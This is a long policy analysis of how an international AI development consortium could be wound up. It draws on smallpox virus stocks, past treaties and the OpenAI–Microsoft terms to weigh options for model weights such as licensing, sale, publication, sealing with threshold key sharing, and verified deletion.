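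The WHO oversees the stocks, but the two governments own the laboratories, employ the staff and control the freezers. In September 1994 Russian authorities moved their stock from Moscow to VECTOR, a research centre near Novosibirsk. WHO experts inspected the new laboratory the next year, and the WHO formally recognized it as a repository in 1997. The WHO could probably have withheld recognition, but it could not have retrieved the virus.

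Since 2007 the World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, has required an inspection of each smallpox virus repository every two years and a public report with sensitive details removed. According to WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections*, the inspectors usually come after the laboratory has been shut down and decontaminated for annual maintenance. They can then enter areas that are normally hard to reach, but they see little of the laboratory's ordinary work.

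The same page lists no inspections of VECTOR between February 2019 and October 2023, or of the CDC between May 2019 and May 2022. The pandemic probably explains most of these gaps, and inspections have since returned to schedule.

Smallpox inspections faced a harder test when the United States left the WHO on 22 January 2026, according to the CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026). Health experts quoted a year earlier in Talk With Rattan's *Trump's W.H.O. Exit Throws Smallpox Defenses Into Upheaval* (2025) feared that ending the inspections would make other countries suspect a weapons programme. After the withdrawal, the CDC still admitted the inspectors, from 27 April to 1 May. The WHO (2026) found nothing that needed immediate correction and asked for a plan to follow up its recommendations. The United States had good reason to let the inspectors in, because refusing would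 have given Russia an excuse to refuse them too.

### Forty years of postponement

In 1986 a WHO committee concluded that live smallpox virus was no longer needed. One of its members had consulted about sixty virologists in 21 countries, and only five wanted to keep the virus indefinitely. The committee thought that cloned pieces of the virus's DNA, which cannot cause disease, would be enough for later research. In 1990 it called for the virus to be destroyed by December 1993, after scientists had recorded its full genetic sequence.

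Russian researchers finished the first complete sequence of the smallpox virus by the middle of 1992, but virologists at a congress in Glasgow the following year could not agree on destroying the virus, and in 1994 the committee postponed its destruction. The World Health Assembly then set a date of 30 June 1999, but again the virus was not destroyed, and the Assembly allowed the two laboratories to keep it temporarily for research on tests, drugs and safer vaccines. In 2011, after a major review, the Assembly reaffirmed its earlier decisions, according to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019), but again postponed destruction.

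WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)* reports that in its latest decision, in 2024, the Assembly endorsed keeping the virus for smallpox preparedness and for work on mpox, a related disease, and that it plans another review in 2029 or sooner. WHO's *Progress reports* gives a milder account, recording only that member states noted the benefits of the research, said everyone should have access to them, and wanted work on countermeasures to continue.

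### Whether to destroy the virus

The case for destroying the smallpox stocks starts with the danger of an accident or theft, which has grown because most people no longer have immunity. Scientists already have the virus's genetic sequence, and manufacturers can make vaccines without the virus. A review the WHO commissioned in 2010 found that the stocks served no essential public health purpose (Asher 2026, *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab*).

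*Remaining Questions about Clinical Variola Major* makes the political argument that hostile states could use the American and Russian stocks to justify a programme of their own, and that once the official stocks were gone, any new case would have to be deliberate. The second claim is too strong, because an accident with forgotten vials could also start an outbreak. In 2014, staff at a government laboratory in Maryland found six such vials from the 1950s.

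People who want to keep the virus cite the same vials. Other forgotten or secret stocks may exist, and someone could build the virus from its published sequence, as researchers have done with the related horsepox virus. Shchelkunova and Shchelkunov, who work at VECTOR, conclude that destroying the official stocks would be pointless.

That does not follow, because removing one source of risk helps even if others remain. The stronger argument for keeping the virus is that research on it could limit the damage from an outbreak that starts elsewhere. Let $p$ be the yearly chance of an outbreak from the official stocks and $q$ the chance of one from any other source. Suppose an outbreak would do damage $L$ if the research continues and a larger amount $M$ if it stops. Keeping the virus is then the safer choice only if

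$$(p+q)\,L < q\,M, \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{p}{q} < \frac{M-L}{L}.$$

If the official stocks are a tenth as likely to cause an outbreak as all other sources combined, keeping them reduces expected harm only if stopping the research would make an outbreak more than 10% worse. Nobody has good figures for either probability, so much of the dispute is about how much researchers can still learn from the live virus.

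Researchers can probably learn less from live smallpox virus than they once could. Regulators have approved several drugs against smallpox, including tecovirimat and Russia's NIOCH-14, and safer vaccines are available. By 2019 the WHO's advisory committee saw no need for live virus in vaccine work beyond studies it had already approved, and its members were divided on whether diagnostic tests required it. The committee still wanted the virus for developing drugs, according to *Smallpox eradication*, a briefing from the People's Health Movement, which campaigns for the virus to be destroyed.

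Developing new drugs remains the best reason for keeping the smallpox virus. Mpox virus has become resistant to tecovirimat in a few patients who needed long treatment, and in November 2024 the committee recommended work on more antivirals. Weinstein (2011), in *Should Remaining Stockpiles of Smallpox Virus (Variola) Be Destroyed?*, adds that researchers might need the intact virus to understand how it alters the human immune response. Vaccines and drugs developed for smallpox have also helped against mpox, but this past benefit is little evidence of what another decade of research would bring.

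The possibility of synthesis weakens the cases for both destroying and keeping the virus. Destruction would protect less, but it would also be less final, since a laboratory could rebuild the virus if a real need arose. Scientists had produced the first sequence four years before 1996, to prepare for destruction. PHM therefore relies on a mistaken premise when it argues that destroying the stocks in 1996 would have avoided the problem because nobody had sequenced the virus by then.

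The advisory committee's position also deserves some caution. The WHO lists the heads of VECTOR and the CDC's poxvirus branch as representatives alongside the committee's members, and both run laboratories that would lose work if the virus were destroyed. But the members come from several other countries, and they agreed by consensus to advise keeping the virus.

### Who can use it and who can check

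| | Atomic bomb knowledge | UNMOVIC's files | Smallpox virus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who held it | The United States, though British scientists remembered part of it | The UN Secretariat | The United States and Russia |
| Who could use it | The United States freely; Britain after rebuilding what it lacked | Nobody without permission and the Council's acquiescence | The two laboratories, for research the WHO oversees |
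| Who could check | No partner, once Britain gave up its veto in 1948 | The Security Council, through the Secretary-General's reports | WHO inspectors, normally every two years |

The American solution gave the other partners the least. They had helped create the knowledge, but after 1948 they had only limited access to it and no say in how the United States used it. Excluding them also encouraged Britain to duplicate the work, which made it another nuclear power. An excluded partner with enough money and trained scientists is likely to do the same, so keeping everything with one member may not limit the number of holders for long.

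The UN's solution treated members most equally. It worked partly because the Secretariat had no use for the files and governments did not need them for daily work. No government gave up a weapon or an industry by leaving them in a locked room. It would be much harder to persuade states to lock away something that earned money or gave them a military advantage, and the Secretariat has no army to guard the room against a host country determined to get in.

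Russia and the United States, which both hold stocks of smallpox virus, each have an interest in watching the other. Both have kept admitting inspectors even when relations were very poor, and each can point to the other's stock as a reason to keep its own. This makes the arrangement stable, but it also makes destruction of the stocks unlikely. Other countries bear the risk of an accident but can only vote in the World Health Assembly, which cannot force the destruction of the stocks in Atlanta and Novosibirsk.

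Checking is also easier for physical material than for information. The uranium partners could weigh their ore, and inspectors can compare vials with a list, although the Maryland vials weren't on any list. A custodian of a file, a genetic sequence or model weights can show that its own copy is secure but can't prove that no other copy exists.

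## What proposals for an international AI consortium say about its end

Most designs for an international AI consortium give more attention to guarding model weights than to who would receive them if the project closed. None of five prominent proposals from 2023 to 2026 has a winding-up clause like CERN's. One reason is that they are early sketches. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of ways to regulate AI through its chips, places international proposals at "the conceptual or early negotiation stage". Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, defines a "CERN for AI" as a civilian project that pools the resources of many countries and companies. He acknowledges in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that this leaves open the project's goals, members and legal status. Until founders know who the members are, they can hardly decide what each should get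 back. But some of the proposals specify who would own the models and who could release them, and those rules would affect any closure.

### MAGIC and its monopoly

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), the oldest and most centralized of the five proposals, calls for one highly secure facility with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. Member states would outlaw any other training run above a set amount of computing and share the facility's benefits among themselves. The first benefits would probably be scientific results, such as new medicines, which cost almost nothing to share with one more country. Profits from more general systems would come later and need to be divided equitably, but the proposal gives no formula for doing so and does not name an owner for the models.

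MAGIC's monopoly would make it harder to close than an ordinary laboratory, because its members would have to decide what to do with the ban on training elsewhere as well as the property. If the ban lapsed, any member with enough chips could start training at once, perhaps with MAGIC's former scientists. If they kept it, nobody could lawfully continue the work the members had paid for. The League's members left a similar question open when they closed it without naming a new supervisor for South West Africa.

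MAGIC's scientists would sign non-disclosure agreements and promise not to join similar projects after leaving. They would make these promises to MAGIC, so another body would need the right to enforce them after MAGIC was dissolved.

Under Hausenloy and colleagues' proposal, MAGIC would stop building and wait for new evidence if it could not prove its systems safe. The proposal sets no limit on the wait, so the members could pay for an idle facility for years while they argue over whether to close it.

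### Ownership and votes in MacAskill's draft treaty

The philosopher William MacAskill has written much more detailed terms in a plain-English draft treaty, in the appendix to *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), an article from the research organization Forethought. MacAskill says the article is unfinished and that he does not currently plan to continue it. The treaty would create an organization modelled on Intelsat to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the article defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can.

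The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and four countries important to the chip industry: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders 15% between them. Other countries and large companies could buy 23% in stages. The remaining 10% would go to countries that respect the limits on training, half of it divided equally and half by population.

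The organization would own its intellectual property, including the models, so a member's equity would entitle it to part of the profits but not to a copy of the weights. The AIIB's members would share a surplus by capital stock, but the draft has no similar rule for sharing one by equity. Under such a rule, the United States would get $52 billion of a $100 billion surplus, and the other founders would get $15 billion. The draft gives countries outside the organization a fraction of the profits but no clear claim on the assets.

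Members could pass the rights to private companies, or release a model's weights, only by a "major decision", which requires two thirds of the votes. The main text of the article also requires the agreement of two thirds of the founding members, but the draft treaty does not.

This omission could leave the allies with no say at all. Votes follow equity, but companies that buy equity get no votes. If the organization counts only the equity that carries votes, the American share depends on who else can vote:

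| Who has votes | Equity with votes | US share of votes | Can the US reach two thirds alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders only | 67% | 77.6% | Yes |
| Founders and countries that respect the limits | 77% | 67.5% | Yes |
| Founders and countries that have bought the whole 23% | 90% | 57.8% | No |
| All of these | 100% | 52% | No |

With 52% of the equity, the United States would have at least two thirds of the votes whenever no more than 78% of the equity carried votes, since $52/78 = 2/3$. That would be the case before anyone bought any of the 23%, and also if companies bought all of it. The United States could then transfer the models to an American company even if every ally objected. Under the founders' condition, it would need the agreement of at least five of the other eight founders.

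The organization could instead require major decisions to have the support of two thirds of all equity, including non-voting equity. That would protect the allies, but if only the founders could vote, they would have just 67% between them, so any founding ally with more than a third of a percentage point could block a major decision.

The list of major decisions does not include dissolution. Read literally, the draft makes dissolution an ordinary decision, which needs only a simple majority, so the United States could close the organization alone. The other members could reply that closure amounts to amending the treaty, which is a major decision, or that the general law of treaties requires everyone's consent. The two sides would probably already be on bad terms when they had this argument. The gap also fits the plan's core idea, which Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series*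 (2026) describes as giving other countries influence over relatively few decisions.

MacAskill's draft treaty is meant to be interim. Its members would have to make definitive arrangements within five years of the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever came sooner. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when AGI had arrived. A member that was doing well under the interim terms would have a reason to want a late date. The draft sets no default arrangements in case the members miss the deadline. It also lacks a protection found in Intelsat's interim agreement, which required the definitive arrangements to safeguard what its signatories had invested.

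### Passing on chips and weights during the project

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, comes closer to a plan for the assets, because his proposed partnership would pass many of them on while still operating. The United States would lead it, with allied governments and private companies as partners. The partnership would order next-generation chips in advance, build a data centre with them and train a model. It could then sell or transfer the chips to licensed companies or public bodies in participating states and buy the next generation. Belfield expects a decision on each new round every one to two years.

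The partnership could keep the trained model and let people use it over a network. Or it could send the weights to licensed bodies in each participating state, which would adapt the model and offer it to their own users.

If the partners stopped between rounds, they would have relatively little left to divide, because the older chips would already have new owners and each state might already have the model. Of the five proposals, this one would probably make a consortium easiest to close, although Belfield designed the rounds to let investment grow gradually, not to make closure easier.

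The licensed bodies would still need supervision after the partnership closed. Belfield compares them with nuclear power stations that receive fuel from a central enrichment plant. An international AI agency could check that the licensed bodies did not copy the weights or retrain the model for dangerous uses. Its inspections could continue after the partnership ended because the agency would be a separate organization.

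But a power station uses up its fuel and needs more, whereas a licensed body could run the same weights for years. The partnership could punish a licensee by withholding the next model only while it was still training better ones. Belfield does not specify whether the licences would continue after training stopped, as ITER's do, or what an ally that withdrew early would have to return. The terms of withdrawal matter because he expects the US government to make the final decisions, which leaves withdrawal as one of the allies' main forms of pressure.

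### The European and "bridge power" proposals

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes an institution for the EU and close partners such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. It would cost an estimated €30–35 billion over its first three years. The institution would publish its safer models for anyone to use. If a model were too risky to publish, qualified firms could license its weights in exchange for funding. The institution would keep the most dangerous models in-house and sell only access to them.

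Under this policy, many models would already have other holders if the consortium closed. Everyone would have the published ones, and licensed firms would have theirs. The most dangerous models would have no other holder, and the blueprint includes no plan for who should take them. The blueprint would also allow members to expel a state for a serious breach, such as passing on technology without permission, but it includes no terms for a refund or for recovering what that state had already received.

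Petropoulos and colleagues favour making the institution an EU joint undertaking, partly because one can be set up quickly. The EU's supercomputing body, EuroHPC, took this form and was operating ten months after it was proposed. The EU regulation they cite for existing joint undertakings bars paying surplus revenue to members unless the governing board decides otherwise or the undertaking is being wound up. The legal form might therefore help with leftover money, but not with the models. The fusion machine JET also belonged to a joint undertaking, and Britain was left to pay for dismantling it.

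*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", mid-sized economies that want to avoid depending on American or Chinese AI. The founders would choose whether to license the models, run them centrally for members, publish them or combine these methods. The paper assumes licensing as an illustration, and suggests that a member's access could depend on how much it contributes.

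Much of the computing could take place in data centres that members already control. If the consortium broke up, each member could keep its own centre, much as the East African states kept the railways and harbours on their territory. But the model would be the joint product of all the centres, and none would have an obvious claim to it. Abecassis and colleagues also point out that leading AI companies rely more on trade secrets than on patents. A patent has a registered owner who can sell or license it, whereas former staff can take a trade secret with them, as Eurochemic's engineers did with what they had learned at Mol.

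According to the memo, even if the partnership never caught up with the leading companies, its members would still have gained trained researchers, good datasets and useful infrastructure. That is a reasonable argument for taking the risk, but a dataset that several states had paid for would still need an owner or a rule on who could use it.

### How treaties that limit technology end

MAGIC and MacAskill's organization would both restrict AI development elsewhere, so their founders would also need to plan for the end of those limits, with few examples to copy. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) surveyed arms-control and environmental treaties, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement on climate change, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty.

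Some of these treaties could still end for all members. The START treaty on nuclear weapons had a term of fifteen years, and after a minimum period one state's notice could end the naval treaty for everyone. But none set a test for whether the treaty had achieved its purpose. Their provisions for ending mainly covered withdrawal by a single state.

Finke's survey covers limits on what states may do, not joint projects with property to divide, so it isn't evidence that a consortium's founders would forget about their assets. Coordinating the end of the organization with the end of its treaty would be harder than planning for the assets. Under MacAskill's draft, for example, members need the organization's approval to train a model with more than $10^{27}$ calculations, and nobody could give it if the organization closed while the treaty stayed in force.

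Finke recommends a five-year term for an agreement to cap the computing used in AI training. During that time, a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A state could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. Four months is about the shortest time in which a frontier data centre has been built.

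Finke acknowledges that a fixed end date lets developers who expect the cap to lapse spend the remaining time preparing to expand. Members of a consortium could do the same by hoarding chips, recruiting its scientists or copying its data before the deadline.

### Settling the terms now or later

Members can agree on shares more easily before they know who will gain from them. Kenya had little wish to discuss shares once it held most of the East African assets. The founders of an AI consortium would know more about their prospects than Kenya did in 1967. Abecassis and colleagues put the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75% in 2025, and the EU's at 5%. Even so, the founders could not know which members would have the best data centres or the most use for a particular model when the project ended.

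America's allies may also have more bargaining power at the start. Forethought notes that the United States depends on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories for advanced chips, but that this could change once it has enough chips to develop AGI. Threatening to withhold supplies would then give the allies much less leverage.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes a more extreme possibility, in which AI progress is so fast that the first project to build AGI might in effect become a world government. The project could still publish its models or give the weights to political leaders, but only if it chose to. An earlier promise to renegotiate would give little protection to a member that could no longer enforce it.

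Yet the same article recommends interim terms, arguing that designing a good government for such a world is very hard and that people will do it better after more thought and with help from advanced AI. This is probably the best reason to wait, but waiting is safe only if the members keep enough power over the project to insist on a fair negotiation.

The assets are also hard to foresee. In 2023 Hausenloy and colleagues suggested banning training runs outside the consortium above $10^{24}$ calculations, and by 2026 MacAskill's proposed limit was a thousand times higher. Founders can't know whether their last model will be a product that many companies want to buy or something too dangerous to sell. Arguing over every possibility could delay the project. Putting off some disagreements helped Intelsat's founders sign their interim agreements in 1964, two years after the American law that began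 the process.

That delay suited both sides. The allies accepted an American vote share of about 60% because everyone expected the US technological lead to shrink, and the definitive terms capped the share at 40%. The United States got early control over the choice of satellites. Forethought warns that the United States may refuse a similar bargain on AI if it expects its lead to grow. Its allies should then be wary of waiting too. For example, an ally that could secure 15% of the benefits now might, if it waited, have a 60% chance of getting 20% and a 40% chance of getting nothing. Its expected share from waiting would be 12%, so it should settle now.

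The founders could settle the procedure for dissolution at the start and leave the division of particular assets until they know what those are. They would need to agree on the majority required to dissolve the consortium, who would run the liquidation, and whether any ban on training models outside the consortium would remain in force. Petropoulos and colleagues' plan for changing an institution's governance as AI improves sets the triggers and responses in advance. The founders could do the same for dissolution, for instance by agreeing that no private buyer may receive a model that passes a set threshold for helping to make biological weapons.

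The members would also need a default in case the later talks failed, and any member that benefited from the default could wait. If MacAskill's interim terms continued until the members replaced them, the United States could keep its 52% by rejecting every offer. If training had to stop at the deadline, all the members would have a reason to compromise, but rivals outside the consortium could catch up during the pause. Intelsat's members took four years from their first conference on definitive terms to bring those terms into force. At that pace, a consortium with a five-year deadline would have to start negotiating almost as soon as it had AGI.

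## Who would receive the model weights

The model weights would be hard to divide even if the founders had agreed every percentage in advance. The contribution rule assumes that an asset has a price and one holder at a time, but weights are a file that any holder can easily copy. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, puts the best openly available models at about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a cluster of a few can run it, so a member that left with a copy could use it. The consortium could not recall the copy, because the member could make another before returning it.

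### Why the weights have no fixed value

The value of a copy depends partly on who else has one. Suppose a model would earn $90 million a year for a sole owner. Two competing owners would undercut each other and might earn $30 million each, and nine might earn $1 million each. The total falls from $90 million to $60 million to $9 million, so the members can't calculate the surplus until they have decided who gets a copy. Sharing reduces the value less for some other uses. Nine health ministries could search for new drugs with the same model and hardly interfere with one another. A military advantage, however, disappears once a rival has the same model.

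The members could try to compensate one another as Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda did. Each would owe the value of its own copy minus its agreed percentage of the value of all the copies.

The three members in the earlier example contributed 60%, 30% and 10% of the money. Suppose each gets a copy, worth $50 million to the first, $10 million to the second and nothing to the third, which has no chips to run it on. To divide the total value in proportion to contributions, the first would owe $8 million to the second and $6 million to the third. But measuring what a government will gain from a model is much harder than counting railway wagons, and every member would have a reason to say that its own copy was of little use.

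If a buyer is free to train its own model, it should pay roughly no more for the old weights than a replacement would cost to train. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computing needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, a newcomer could match a model that cost $9 billion to train two years later for between $2.5 million and about $1 billion. If a ban on outside training outlived the consortium, this limit would no longer apply, and the old weights might be worth more than they had cost.

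### What a liquidator would have to list

Before the members could decide who got the weights, a liquidator would have to find out which files existed. The final models would be easy to identify, but developers also save checkpoints during training so that they can restart after a fault. A late checkpoint may be nearly as capable as the finished model, and one from before safety training may answer requests that the finished model would refuse.

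*Unlearning at Scale* (2025), a paper on removing training data from language models, draws attention to another item, the optimizer state, which is a set of running figures that the training program keeps for the weights. Two models with identical weights but different optimizer states will develop differently with further training. A member that received only the weights could run the model but could not resume training exactly where the consortium had stopped.

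Members or outsiders may also have made their own models from the consortium's. A member might have fine-tuned a model by training it further on the member's own data, such as hospital records. The result would combine a joint asset with a private one. Or a member might have distilled a model by training a smaller one on its outputs. A distilled model contains no copy of the original weights, and anyone with enough access to the original over a network could try to make one. Under Forethought's draft treaty, the organization owns its models, but it is unclear whether this covers a model that a member distilled at its own expense.

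Backups are the hardest copies to count. Barnett notes that ordinary training practices produce many copies, and engineers put more on the machines that serve users. *Unlearning at Scale* points out that removing data from one store does not prove it is gone from backups, caches and checkpoints. MacAskill expects the organization to hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop the AI. Company staff would therefore work with the weights every day, and the liquidator would need their help too.

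The liquidator could keep a list of hashes, one for each file. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. Identical files have identical hashes, so inspectors could quickly check a file against the list. But changing a single weight gives the file a completely different hash without noticeably affecting the model. The list would therefore help honest members account for their copies but would not expose a member that had altered and hidden one.

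### Six outcomes

| Outcome | Who gains most | What members can undo | What others can check | Closest case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One successor | The successor's members | They can share the weights later | One holder's security and use | The League's transfer to the UN |
| A copy for each member | Members with enough chips | Nothing | Little, unless every member admits inspectors | The know-how from Eurochemic |
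| Licensed bodies | The licensees and their users | The permission, but not the copy | Use on inspected machines | ITER's continuing licences |
| Sale to a company | The buyer, and members with large shares | Little, unless the contract allows it | Whatever the buyer must report | Intelsat |
| Public release | Anyone with enough chips | Nothing | Nothing, since use is unrestricted | CERN's published research |
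| Sealing or deletion | People whom misuse would harm | Sealing; deletion only by training again | That a sealed copy is intact, or that a known machine is empty | UNMOVIC's files and the smallpox stocks |

A single successor would be the simplest recipient, especially if it had the same members as the old organization, as the UN largely did when it took over from the League. If the successor left out some members, they would lose a model they had helped pay for. It could compensate them by giving them access to the model over a network, but it could also cut off that access. An excluded member with enough chips might then train its own model, much as Britain built its own atomic bomb.

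Giving every member a copy looks fairer, but it favours those that already have large data centres. It also increases the risk of theft. Suppose each holder has a 2% chance of losing its copy to thieves in any year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of $n$ holders does so within $y$ years is

$$1 - 0.98^{ny}.$$

Over five years, the chance of a theft is about 10% with one holder and 60% with nine. In practice, the risk would differ between holders, and thieves would probably target the weakest one.

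A study by RAND, a research organization, found that without government help it may be impossible to stop a determined state from stealing weights (cited in Hastings-Woodhouse, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, 2025). The holders here would be governments, but some would have much weaker security services than others, and they could not easily check each other's security. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), inspectors may easily confirm that a data centre is secure enough to prevent the theft of chips, but weights need much stronger security, which is harder to verify.

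### Licences and sales

Belfield's licensed bodies would limit the number of holders and give inspectors a list of places to visit. Special hardware could help the inspectors. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes devices that would let a data centre produce verifiable records of what its chips had done. But the records would not cover data centres without the devices, so a licensee could run its approved copy on the monitored machines and a second copy somewhere else.

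If a licensee broke the rules, the licensor could withdraw its permission, and a court might then stop the licensee from selling services based on the model, but the licensee would still have the weights. Intelsat's regulators could withhold its frequencies. Someone would need similar power over the holder of a model, perhaps by controlling its supply of new chips. The consortium could not do this once it had closed.

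A sale to a company best fits the contribution rule because it turns the weights into money. The buyer would pay most for an exclusive copy, but the members could only promise exclusivity, not prove it. Suppose an exclusive copy is worth $10 billion to the buyer and a non-exclusive one $4 billion. If the buyer sees a 30% chance that some member has secretly kept a usable copy, the expected value of the purchase falls to $8.2 billion. This suspicion would cost the members $1.8 billion even if none of them had kept a copy.

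The members should also expect the first buyer to resell the weights. If that buyer went bankrupt, a court could sell them to the highest bidder. A contract with the first buyer might not bind the next one, so the founders' governments could pass laws requiring any later holder to accept the original restrictions. Intelsat's public duties outlasted several owners partly because American regulators had attached them to its licences.

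### The terms between OpenAI and Microsoft

The closest existing contract is between two American companies, Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019. Under the latest terms, which Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April, it has a licence to OpenAI's intellectual property for models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, and Microsoft no longer pays a revenue share to OpenAI.

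The two companies' previous agreement, which OpenAI (2025) described that October, distinguished models from the knowledge of how to make them. Microsoft's rights to "research", meaning the confidential methods used to develop models, were to end by 2030. These rights also covered models that OpenAI intended only for research or internal use. Microsoft had separate rights to the weights and architecture of other models, and to the code for running and fine-tuning them. The April announcement mentions only models and products, so it is unclear whether the separate deadline for research still applies.

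A consortium could use the same distinction. Some members might let a departing partner keep a working model but not the methods for building a better one.

The 2025 agreement also made some rights depend on AGI. The revenue payments would stop if OpenAI declared that it had built AGI and an independent panel verified the claim. Willison (2026), a software developer who followed the changes in wording, quotes a joint statement of 27 February in which the companies said that the definition of AGI and the process for verifying it were unchanged. Two months later, the companies made the payments "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison took to mean that the AGI clause was no longer in effect.

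MacAskill's draft treaty uses a similar trigger for its definitive arrangements. OpenAI and Microsoft, which had so much money at stake, replaced their trigger with fixed dates. This is a warning to the treaty's drafters that such a trigger may be unworkable, but the companies may have dropped theirs for another reason. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that the immediate reason for the talks was OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon's cloud service.

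Microsoft also kept its shareholding separate from its right to use the models. In October 2025 it owned about 27% of OpenAI's new for-profit company, a stake worth roughly $135 billion. Shares alone would have given it a claim on OpenAI's value but no automatic right to the weights. America's allies would be in that position under MacAskill's draft. They might do better to accept slightly less equity in exchange for a licence that would survive dissolution.

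Neither announcement covers what happens after the licence expires, such as whether Microsoft must delete its copies, or what would happen to Microsoft's rights if OpenAI closed. The two companies have good commercial reasons to settle these questions when they arise. OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in revenue in the quarter ending 30 September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total (Bishop 2026, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*). Members of a consortium that was breaking up might have much less to lose from a dispute.

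### Public release

If the consortium published the weights, its members would have no reason to compensate one another for copies, because anyone could have one. They would give up any income from selling access, and states that had paid nothing would benefit too. Publication would suit a model that was useful but no more dangerous than those already available.

However, Barnett classes the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to undo. Barnett's definition of such a model includes one that someone could modify to cause catastrophic harm, so the members would have to test what a hostile user could turn the model into as well as how it behaved when they published it. Some models also become more capable when users let them run longer on each problem, so a model that passed its tests could become more dangerous later as users gained access to more chips.

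Releasing the model might also become safer with time. A model that was ahead of all others when the consortium closed might be ordinary three years later, and defences against its misuse might have improved. The members could keep it private at first and set a date for deciding whether to release it, after new tests. They would have to give some surviving body the money and authority to run those tests.

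### Sealing the weights or deleting them

When members can't agree, sealing the weights is probably the best default. They could later license, sell, publish or delete a sealed model, but they could not recall one they had already given out. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that a centralized AGI project should plan from the start for what comes afterwards. The founders could agree on this default before they knew what the model could do.

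However, if the weights were sealed, a model that could have helped doctors or engineers would sit unused and lose its commercial value. Sealing them would also favour any member that had secretly kept a copy, since the honest members would have none.

Deleting the weights would protect against theft of the consortium's own copies, but other developers could eventually train a similar model, just as a laboratory could rebuild the smallpox virus. If the law allowed others to train, the delay might be short, because the computing required would fall every year. Deletion would still be worthwhile if the members needed a year or two to prepare defences, or if they kept the limits on training after the consortium closed.

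### Nine parts of one key

MacAskill suggests that, if technically feasible, the organization encrypt the weights and give each of its nine founding members part of the decryption key, so that no single custodian has to be trusted with them. Two thirds of the founders, or six, would have to combine their parts to decrypt the weights. He intends this mainly to stop the United States from taking the models for itself, but it would also be a way to seal them after dissolution.

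The standard method of threshold key sharing, published by the cryptographer Adi Shamir in 1979, makes the key the starting height of a curve. If any two holders should be able to recover the key, the curve is a straight line. Suppose the key is 7 and the line rises by 3 with each step. The first holder gets the height after one step, which is 10, the second gets 13 and the third gets 16. Any two of them can draw the line through their points and follow it back to 7. A single holder can't, because lines through one point can start at any height.

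To require six holders, the organization would use a curve that takes six points to determine:

$$f(x) = K + a_1x + a_2x^2 + a_3x^3 + a_4x^4 + a_5x^5.$$

Here $K$ is the key, the organization chooses the five $a$ values at random, and founder number $i$ receives $f(i)$. Real systems keep only the remainders after dividing by a large prime, so that someone with five parts learns nothing about the key.

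Nine founders can form 84 groups of six. The United States belongs to 56 of these groups, and the other 28 consist only of its allies. Under the draft, six allies could therefore rebuild the key without American consent, although they could never pass a major decision without it.

The key parts would also keep working after the treaty ended. Any six founders with access to the encrypted file could open it, even twenty years later, against the wishes of the other three. The members could make this unlawful, but the encryption scheme would still allow it.

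If four founders destroyed their parts, the remaining five could never rebuild the key. In general, with $n$ parts and a threshold of $t$, any $t$ holders can open the file, and any $n - t + 1$ can make it permanently unreadable by destroying their parts. Raising the threshold from six to eight would make the model harder to misuse, but any two founders could then destroy an asset that all nine had paid for. With a threshold of five, either action would take five founders.

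This gives the founders a fairly robust way to delete a model. No founder can prove that it has destroyed its part, because a part is even easier to copy than the weights. But if all nine promised to destroy their parts, the key would be lost even if up to five of them secretly kept theirs. A founder that destroyed its own part would need only three others to do the same.

All of this fails if anyone has an unencrypted copy. To run a model, operators normally have to decrypt the weights and load them into the chips' memory, and someone who controls the machines may be able to copy them. Half of the organization's computing would be in the United States, and a company's engineers would run at least some of it. Someone with an unencrypted copy would not need the key, so the model would survive even if all nine founders destroyed their parts of it. MacAskill also wants all the founders to have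 access to kill switches for the data centres, but these could not delete a copy that someone had already taken elsewhere.

A similar problem arises if six founders rebuild the key even once, because any of them could keep it and open the file again alone. The organization would have to encrypt the weights with a new key after each use and delete every file the old key could open. Threshold sharing would therefore work best for a model that the consortium had finished using, and it would work only if the consortium had tightly controlled unencrypted copies from the start.

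### What a machine can prove about deletion

Researchers have developed ways for a device to prove that it has wiped its memory. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) calls this a proof of secure erasure. In an early version from 2010, the computer checking the erasure sends the device enough random data to fill its memory. The device must then run a calculation on all the data, using the last part to arrive as the key. It can't start until it has the key, so it has to store the random data, overwriting whatever was there before.

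The device can cheat by passing the work to another machine, so most of these methods assume that it has no outside help. Bursuc and colleagues relaxed this assumption with methods that time the device's answers to a series of quick questions. These remain secure as long as communication with any outside helper is relatively slow.

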